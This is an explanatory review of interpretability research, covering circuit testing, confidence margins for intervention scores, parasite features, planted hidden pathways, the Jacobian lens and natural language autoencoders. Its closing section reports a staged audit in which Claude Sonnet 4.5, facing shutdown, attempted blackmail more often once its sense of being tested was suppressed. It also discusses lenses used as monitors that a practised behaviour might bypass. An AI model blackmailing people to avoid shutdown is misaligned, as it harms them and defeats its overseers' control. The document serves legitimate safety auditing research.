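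When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in it, even if the search selected only one of them. For the connections common to all conditions in the largest model, this raised accuracy by 85 points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit diagram can therefore seem to explain behaviour that depends heavily on connections it doesn't show.

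In this study, EAP-IG's circuits for the largest model produced the right word 2% of the time, compared with 88% for ACDC circuits of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to EAP-IG ranking edges separately, which means the selected edges may not connect. The study used different tasks and models from MIB, and also a stricter standard, since the right word had to score higher than every other token and not just one wrong answer.

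Li and Subramani found nearly the same components on every example, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found that most edges changed between samples. These findings on repeatability seem to disagree, but both can be right because two circuits may contain the same heads and MLPs and connect them differently. The studies also tested circuits differently: Li and Subramani mostly deleted the circuit and measured the damage, while Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept it and ablated everything else.

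They agree that overlap between diagrams is a poor guide to what a network computes. Unrelated tasks can share most of their components, and one mechanism can produce many different sets of edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. That works for edges, but Li and Subramani's results suggest that very few neurons would remain if the same rule were applied to them.

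### How precise the scores are

An IIA of 90% usually means that 90% of a sample of swaps succeeded. Another sample would give a slightly different number. Patching effects and faithfulness scores also vary from sample to sample, but papers often report these measures without a margin of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) explains how to calculate one. It treats each score as an estimate of an average over stated sets of inputs and interventions.

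If a researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance and each scores between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average lies within

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one. With 1,000 swaps and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 points either way. With 50 swaps it is 19 points. MIB's private test set for multiple-choice questions has only 50 examples, so small differences between methods there may be chance. (The formula is cautious, and comparing two methods on the same swaps usually gives a smaller margin for the difference.)

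This formula fails if the researcher looks at the results along the way and stops when they look good, because each look is another chance to be misled. Asiaee's solution is to divide the permitted error among all possible stopping points, with

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

after n swaps. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the δₙ add up to δ, and the margins hold at every n together. The price is a wider margin, which at 1,000 swaps grows from 4.3 to 9.5 points.

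Researchers also tend to chase failures. Suppose 10% of the planned swaps are of a difficult type that fails half the time, and the rest never fail, so the true failure rate is 5%. The researcher notices and raises the difficult type to 37% of the tests. The measured failure rate is now 18.5%. To correct for this, Asiaee multiplies each result by a weight,

w = (planned probability of this swap) / (actual probability of this swap)

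which is 0.10/0.37 for the difficult type. The average becomes 0.37 × 0.5 × 0.10/0.37 = 5%, as it should be. The researcher can choose the next swap in any way that depends on earlier results, as long as they choose before seeing its outcome and record its probability. Each weighted result then has the right average whatever came before, so the choices can't bias the total. To stop any weight from becoming huge, a fixed share of the tests must follow the original plan.

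These margins can be too wide to be useful, because they ignore how much the results vary. A tighter version imagines a gambler who bets against a proposed value m for the true average, with capital

K = Π (1 + λₜ(Bₜ − m))

where Bₜ is the result of test t and λₜ is a bet placed beforehand. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%. So the researcher can rule out every m against which it does. When the results barely vary, the gambler quickly gets rich betting against wrong values, and the interval shrinks fast.

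Asiaee tried this on circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. Patching their activations recovered 96 to 97% of the logit difference in the Mary and John task. After 2,000 tests, the simple method's margin was 7 points and the betting method's was about half a point. To confirm that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90%, the simple method needed 1,875 tests and the betting method 102. Targeting likely failures didn't speed up this kind of confirmation. In an experiment on a network that recognises digits, it helped to find failures but doubled the number of tests needed for confirmation.

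The digit network also shows how much a score depends on the interventions used to compute it. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped the values of some remaining units between inputs and compared the reduced network with the original. The two agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct for their own swap rate. A narrow margin doesn't establish which rate is relevant, or whether the high-level model describes the network's real mechanism.

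Reporting the best of many results requires a further correction. If a researcher tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and reports the best one, the simplest correction is to divide δ by 144. The same caution applies to the best-layer scores in MIB and to any alignment that a researcher picked after trying dozens of locations.

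## 2025 to 2026: when a successful intervention gives the wrong explanation

A precisely measured score can still support a wrong explanation. In 2025 and 2026, researchers produced alignments that scored extremely well but had to be wrong, including some on untrained networks.

### Any algorithm fits any network

DAS looks for a variable in rotated coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, though, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm that solves a task then aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

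- There are only countably many possible inputs, which is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it, even if no input does.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give every variable its own coordinate in the right order, with one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

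Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly every token.

The network that adds three digits illustrates the idea of the proof. Its 1,000 inputs can be numbered from 000 to 999. The alignment map can send the activation for input 123 to the point (123, 123), the activation for 247 to (247, 247), and so on. The second coordinate is supposed to hold the variable a + b, and the first is spare. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so a + b can be computed from the second.

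Swapping the second coordinate from source (2, 4, 7) into base (1, 2, 3) gives (123, 247), a point that belongs to no input. The map must turn this point back into an activation, and the researcher is free to choose which. If the hypothesis is that the network computes a + b first, the predicted answer is 9, so the researcher picks an unused activation that makes the network output 9. If the hypothesis is b + c, the researcher picks one that gives 12. Doing this for all 999,000 pairs of different inputs gives a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for either hypothesis. The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist, and the first guarantees that there are enough of them for every pair.

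Such a map is a lookup table of the algorithm's predictions. The network only has to produce the answer the map specifies. The network's own ability to do the task matters when there is no swap, which is why the theorem requires the fifth assumption.

### Aligning networks that can't do the task

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and we cannot expect to learn a map like the one above from examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks and compared them with the rotations that DAS uses.

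They started with the 2023 task of deciding whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. With rotations, the IIA fell sharply in the network's third layer, as in the original experiments. With non-linear maps it was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the map. On untrained networks, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, where chance is about 50%. But the IIA for one false hypothesis, "which object comes first", stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the non-linear map was too small to use the information.

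Sutter and colleagues tested sentences of the Mary and John type on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the third name repeated the first or the second. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. The non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, but less well with the trained 31M and 70M models, which had learned some English but not this task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the small models' activations bunch together late in training, making inputs harder for a map to separate.

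They also followed the 410M model through training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000, but a map with eight layers had a near-perfect IIA from the start. The IIA of a rotation rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy.

This leaves researchers with what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss a variable that the model encodes non-linearly, but a more flexible map may find a variable that isn't there, and researchers have no principle for choosing how flexible the map should be. They had the same problem with probes and never fully solved it.

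### Is a linear map safe?

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. The 410M model's training curves support this, since the rotation's score at least followed what the model could do. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formalize this intuition. The rotation's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may have supplied part of the answer.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the reply look weaker still. It tested the rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are", which no competent model of English follows. The model should continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". But a linear map can make it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb.

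Swapping the first coordinate of an invertible linear map changes the base activation h_b to

h′ = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w

where h_s is the source activation. The vector r reads a difference between the two inputs, and w is the direction in which the swap moves the activation. The map must satisfy r · w = 1, but otherwise r and w can point in different directions.

Suppose an activation has one coordinate for the subject's gender (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman") and another that controls the verb (negative for "is", positive for "are"). Both subjects are singular, so "man" is at (−1, −1) and "woman" at (1, −1). Take r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the difference along r is 2, and the swap gives

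(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1).

The model now gives "are" the higher probability. The model itself has no rule connecting the two coordinates; the map connects them by reading one and writing to the other. *Parasite Features* takes its title from such combinations. They resemble the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described in 2023, except that the map writes to a direction the model uses all the time.

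In a rotation, r and w are the same vector. The best rotation in this example is along the diagonal and moves the verb coordinate only from −1 to 0, the boundary between "is" and "are". Rotations are therefore harder to misuse, but a second theorem in the paper shows that they can also create parasite features if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart.

The experiments used a rotation followed by a small linear map on two coordinates, and adding this map was enough to produce the false agreement rule in Pythia 1B. In Qwen2 1.5B, at the best layer, a swap with the added map made the intended verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the figures were about 13 times for the plain rotation and 12 for the more flexible map, so restricting the map to rotations may not have helped there.

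Verb number in English doesn't depend on gender, so that parasite feature is unlikely to mislead anyone. A false finding of a carried 1 in addition could mislead people, because carrying is a reasonable hypothesis about how a model adds. In the MIB benchmark, DAS had found no good evidence of a carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B. With the extra linear step, Sutter, Yao and colleagues could swap the supposed carry and change the answer by 10, as the hypothesis predicts. But after three further checks, they conclude that this "carry" is probably a parasite feature too.

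1. **Try hypotheses that are certainly false.** The same kind of map could make the "carry" change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition has a variable that adds 7 whenever the last digits sum to ten or more.
2. **Remove the subspace.** Ablating the map's two dimensions lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. (Other components could have compensated, so this is not conclusive.)
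3. **Look at the geometry.** They moved activations to many points in the two dimensions and recorded the output. The direction that separated inputs with a carry from inputs without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For real agreement between a subject's number and its verb, the two directions could coincide, and each group of inputs already lay in the region for its own answer.

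The first check seems the most useful because it can be run without a theory of what a genuine variable looks like. It serves as a control for alignment maps, as random labels do for probes. None of the checks rules out that Llama carries a 1 in some way that this map does not capture.

### Do new inputs expose a bad map?

The lookup table in the proof would be useless on an input it had never seen, which suggests a second reply: require that an alignment generalise. An ordinary test set is too weak a check, because the maps for untrained networks also scored highly on held-out examples. But when Sutter and colleagues trained their non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, its IIA was low. The alignments that Wu and colleagues found in an untrained LLaMA model in 2023 also failed when the prompt changed.

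Parasite features can pass this harder test. Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment, which depends on the adjectives. They trained a map so that the type of noun, entertainment or food, would control the answer instead. The map also worked on nouns and adjectives not in its training data. For these, a swap made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other label.

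Generalisation is a good test for memorisation but a poor one for false connections. A map that has memorised particular names fails on new ones. A parasite feature combines two real directions, one that separates food from entertainment in general and one that changes sentiment in general, so it keeps working on new examples as long as those directions do.

The third reply is to start from an account of how networks represent information and allow only the maps that fit it. If a researcher has good reason to think that a model represents a variable linearly, a linear map is appropriate, and Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding this case by case. Such a reason is hard to establish, because interventions are the main evidence about representation and their results depend on the map. Comparing several kinds of map on the same model, as in the training curves, gives some evidence without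 assuming which kind is right, but nobody has shown how to use such a comparison to choose between them.

### Several algorithms for one network

Even when the map is sound, there can be more than one explanation. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that more than one algorithm can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of that network.

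A simple case needs no learned map. It arises if a layer of the addition network stores a, b and c in three separate neurons, and later layers add them. With the same base (1, 2, 3) and source (2, 4, 7) as before, swapping the first two neurons gives 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, as predicted by "compute a + b first". Swapping the last two gives 1 + 4 + 7 = 12, as predicted by "compute b + c first". Both hypotheses have an IIA of 100% over all pairs of inputs. Testing later layers could distinguish the hypotheses, because a layer that stores only a + b and c would rule out the second. If the later layers add all three numbers in one step, there is no such layer, and neither order describes the network better.

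Non-uniqueness and parasitism are separate problems. A parasite feature can be false even when it is the only alignment a search finds, while the two orders of addition here are both harmless descriptions of what the layer makes available.

### Activations the model would not produce

All of these methods replace part of an activation, on the assumption that the result is a state the model could be in. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (November 2025) examines that assumption. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. With enough swaps, some results will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

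The researchers then measured three methods on real models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. With all three, the altered activations differed from ordinary ones by more than ordinary ones differed from one another. These methods therefore seem to normally produce off-distribution activations, although the measurements compare whole sets of activations and don't show what share of individual interventions do so.

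Many of the unusual activations that interventions create are harmless. For example, if an intervention adds an unusual component v to an activation h, and the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix W with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the rest of the network runs as before. Whether an unusual activation is a problem also depends on the claim being tested. It may be fine as evidence that a subspace can control the output, but misleading as evidence about how the model normally computes that output.

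The harmful kind activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive in that context. In a small example from the same work, an activation x has four coordinates and feeds three neurons:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers A if any neuron is above zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two ordinary activations. The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to a B activation should turn it into an A.

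| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Ordinary A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Ordinary B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Ordinary B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention succeeds both times, so a success rate of 100% doesn't distinguish the two cases. The first success comes entirely from u₃, which is zero on every ordinary input, while the second uses u₁, as an ordinary A does.

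One proposed safeguard moves each altered activation to the nearest point between ordinary A activations. In this example, both altered activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three neurons are zero and the answer is B. The safeguard therefore removes the false success, but also the success that used an ordinary neuron.

Hidden pathways can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. The researchers extended the example with a third answer, C, and a signal from elsewhere in the network. After the intervention, a signal of 0.9 produces C, although the same signal wouldn't produce C with any ordinary activation. Testing only weaker signals would not reveal this effect.

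As a partial remedy, they added a term to the DAS training loss that pulls each altered activation towards the average of ordinary activations in which the variables have the intended values. On the price task from 2023, giving this term a small weight brought the activations closer to ordinary ones without lowering the IIA. In an artificial task, alignments trained this way also transferred better to new classes. Smaller changes make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out, and they offer no general way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

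### Planting a wrong mechanism to see who finds it

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test for this in September 2026. Much as Asiaee had planted heads in small transformers, they added hidden pathways to four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 7B. Each added unit computes

a(x) = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u · x on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on all these prompts, and the model behaves as before. An intervention can push u · x above b, and then the unit affects the answer. To label an intervention, the researchers run it with the pathways switched on and off. If it gives the intended answer only when they are on, it is a wrong-mechanism success.

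Their detector looks at what happens after the intervention. For each later MLP neuron, they record its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. They then repeat the intervention while forcing every neuron to stay within its range, and measure how much of the logit difference (LD) disappears:

score = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD clamped)) / typical size of LD

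For example, if clamping changes an intervention's logit difference from 3 to −1 and the typical size is 4, the score is 4/4 = 1. A change that has no effect on later layers scores zero, however strange the activation looks. The method doesn't require labels for the interventions.

The tasks were choosing between "he" and "she" and between "is" and "are". For three of the models, the table shows how well each signal separated interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism from genuine successes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. "Visible" pathways push at least some individual neurons outside their ordinary range. "In-range" pathways spread their effect over 128 neurons and keep each one within its range, so only the combination is unusual.

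| Model and task | Distance from ordinary activations, all pathways | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Projection and clamping, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, pronouns | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, verbs | 0.37–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B, pronouns | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B, verbs | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
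| Qwen2.5 7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, verbs | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The first column uses the obvious warning sign, the distance from the altered activation to its nearest ordinary neighbour. It mostly did worse than guessing, because the altered activations tended to be closer to ordinary ones when an intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism than when it succeeded through the genuine one. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can switch the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

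Clamping does well on visible pathways partly because those pathways work by doing exactly what clamping prevents, so in-range pathways are the fairer test. For the last column, the researchers first moved the later activations towards the pattern of their 30 nearest ordinary neighbours, which can catch unusual combinations of activations. This helped with the larger models, but the result for pronouns in Qwen remained at about chance. The detector covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention.

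The planted pathways also showed how DAS behaves when a shortcut is available. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with visible pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes got most of their logit difference from those pathways, even though the models still had their own mechanism for gender. The share was at most 7% on the verb task in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong. Adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut the share on pronouns in GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5%, but also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. Liu and Chen also tested the penalty on a version of DAS that could not use the genuine subspace. This version succeeded less often with the penalty, but at least 92% of its remaining successes with visible pathways were still false.

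It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. For standard interventions in the four original models, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their ordinary range. The exceptions came from the restricted version of DAS in Qwen, where 49 of 154 successes on verbs depended heavily on such neurons in one setting. The low rate elsewhere is encouraging for ordinary patching, but the same check detected at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used planted pathways within the ordinary range, so it would probably miss those that use natural in-range pathways too.

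Clamping later neurons to their normal range could also miss parasite features. When swapping the subject's gender makes a model say "are", the later neurons may behave just as they do after any plural subject. Clamping them to their range on ordinary plural sentences would then change nothing, and the intervention would look genuine. To catch this error, a researcher has to check whether the model ever connects the gender and number directions without intervention, which can't be determined by measuring unusual activity.

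## 2026: reading intermediate layers as words

A learned alignment can mislead because training fits it to the hypothesis under test. A lens, which requires no hypothesis, uses one fixed map per layer to turn any activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic built a lens that works in earlier layers than previous lenses. They also trained language models to describe activations in whole sentences.

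### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the model's last step to an earlier layer. If h is the residual stream there and W_U the unembedding matrix, then

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

This skips all the remaining layers, so it works only if the layer encodes a word along the same direction as the last layer does. Suppose a middle layer encodes "spider" along (1, 0), later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the unembedding vector for "spider" is (0, 1). The dot product of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is zero, so the logit lens misses the word. The problem is worst in early layers because more layers follow that can change the encoding.

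The tuned lens, from 2023, learns a linear map and a constant for each layer. Training adjusts both to make the readout match the model's final prediction, which rewards guessing the answer early. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared it with the logit lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt where "Mars" is an intermediate step to the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but before 58% depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

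### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compute the correction from the model's own derivatives instead of training it. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final stream per small change in one coordinate of the stream at layer ℓ. The lens uses an average of these matrices:

- J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t
- Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

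The average E runs over positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens. In the example above, J_ℓ turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and "spider" gets a score of 1 instead of 0.

The derivative on a single prompt combines a direction's general tendency to make the model output a word, now or later, with whatever the model uses the direction for on that prompt. Averaging over many prompts removes most of the prompt-specific part. Suppose a small push along the "spider" direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 on each of 1,000 prompts, and raises the logit of "eight" by 5 on only the 20 prompts with questions about legs. The average increase is then 1 for "spider" and 0.1 for "eight".

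The researchers tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken concept the model had to compute. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets, though only slightly higher than the logit lens on two of them. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. The researchers regard this as an advantage, because the directions that best predict an answer may not be the ones the model uses to reach it.

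### The J-space

Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, a row of W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough of these vectors can produce any activation at all. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore allow only a few, usually up to 25, with no negative weights:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + … + cₖvₖ, with k ≤ 25 and every c ≥ 0

They call the set of all such sums the J-space. The formula resembles a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, except that the vocabulary determines the dictionary. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

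The readouts mean little in the first third of the network. From about layer 38 to layer 92 they are words for abstract concepts, and after that they are the next token. One experiment suggests that the change at layer 38 happens in the model itself and isn't just produced by the lens. The researchers mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and tracked the residual stream without using the lens. In early layers the stream varied smoothly with the mixture, but from around layer 38 it jumped to one country or the other. They still don't know whether earlier layers lack abstract concepts or whether the lens fails to read them.

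### Changing a step that the model never writes

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". "Spider" appears in the lens at middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To replace it with "ant", the researchers took the two word directions v_s and v_a, found the activation's coordinates c_s and c_a along them, and exchanged the coordinates:

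h′ = h + (c_a − c_s)(v_s − v_a)

This leaves everything at right angles to the two directions unchanged. After they made the swap at every token position, the answer became "6".

They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, which the models answered without written reasoning. The swap put the new answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answers. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contains some of "8", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

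Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also built a vector for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations on prompts about it and subtracting an average over other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space part and the rest, and swapped each part separately. In the first of the table's two tasks, the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. A swap succeeded if the new item reached the top five outputs. The second task used 90 two-step questions, and the new answer had to be the top output.

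| Swapped | Naming the chosen item (%) | Two-step questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 88 | 60 |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59 | 61 |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5 | 28 |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their normal values | 0 | 6 |

The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance in the naming task and about 10 to 15% in the other task. For the naming task, the researchers scaled both parts to the same length, which made the J-space part nearly four times as large relative to the rest as it normally is. That column therefore doesn't measure how much each part contributes in an ordinary run. The last row is more informative because it suggests that even the effect the rest still has passes through the J-space.

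The lens requires no training on the task, unlike distributed alignment search. But its swaps often fail and can still produce off-distribution activations. In a test of whether one concept can serve many uses, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps failed most often where the lens had barely shown the original concept, as with number words.

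In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they added the "lightning" direction while the model read the question, it named lightning at the right point in its reply and not before. Across injected concepts, the model named the right one in 54% of trials. That fell to 9% when they switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best copy the lens's directions between positions. Switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it.

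### What the model does without the J-space

In a broader test, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Removing them over the widest range of layers cut Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero. The model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

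The model can also use information that does not appear in the lens, so an empty readout is poor evidence that the model lacks that information. The earlier work on curved representations found that Claude counts characters to decide where to break a line. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with a fixed line width, the lens showed no numbers, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line in the same passage, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

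Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space with global workspace theory, an account of conscious access developed by neuroscientists including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. In this theory, many specialised brain processes work separately, and a thought becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that they can all access. The J-space is also small, and the paper reports that in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components connect to its directions as to ordinary ones. But the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back, and a transformer has no such loops within a single pass. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also found no evidence of clearly separate specialist modules, and they take no position on whether the model feels anything. The swap and ablation results do not depend on the comparison with the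 brain.

The lens also has practical limits. It has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some concepts may have no suitable word. A list such as "spider", "legs", "eight" doesn't show how the concepts relate. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. Because the lens uses an average of first derivatives, it describes small changes in typical text and may be wrong about large changes or unusual contexts. Claude's weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiments exactly, but the researchers have released their code, and Neuronpedia hosts the lens for open models.

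### Descriptions in whole sentences

A list of single words can't express "the user is probably a native Russian speaker". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to write descriptions of this kind. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor R reads only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

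loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* instead judges a description by how accurately a reconstructor can recover the activation from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser, which writes the description, learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error.

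The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. In some early runs without this step, the text gradually became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The NLAs explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after this fine-tuning and 60 to 80% by the end of training.

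The researchers checked the descriptions in several ways:

- **Hidden codes.** The two copies might have agreed on a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.
- **Known facts.** On five tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative with training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6.
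- **Edits.** For the poem about the carrot and the rabbit, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference to the stream at the line break changed the rhyme about half the time.
- **Training data.** An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They then found such examples.

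The last check is the most convincing, because the evidence came from outside the model and the NLA. The edit is weaker evidence, because putting "mouse" into a description may just make the model more likely to say "mouse". A second edit avoids this problem because its new text named no particular number. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

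The descriptions also contain many false statements, including invented quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved, so a low loss doesn't show that each sentence is true. These checks cover only claims about the input text, but the most interesting claims concern what the model has inferred from it.

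The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Earlier work raised the same worry about powerful probes, which can compute an answer themselves instead of reading it from the activation. Running the verbaliser also takes a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

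### From full decomposition to monitoring

Both methods are already used to audit models before release. In one staged test, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. The Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues then removed the directions for these words, along with related ones. After that, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. The lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so scanning large numbers of transcripts is practical. But the researchers warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does, and they don't consider the lens sufficient on its own.

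Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved towards this kind of work. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now works on problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence goes well and where it has an advantage over other researchers. One of its reasons, quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), is that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models that act in complex environments and reason at length.

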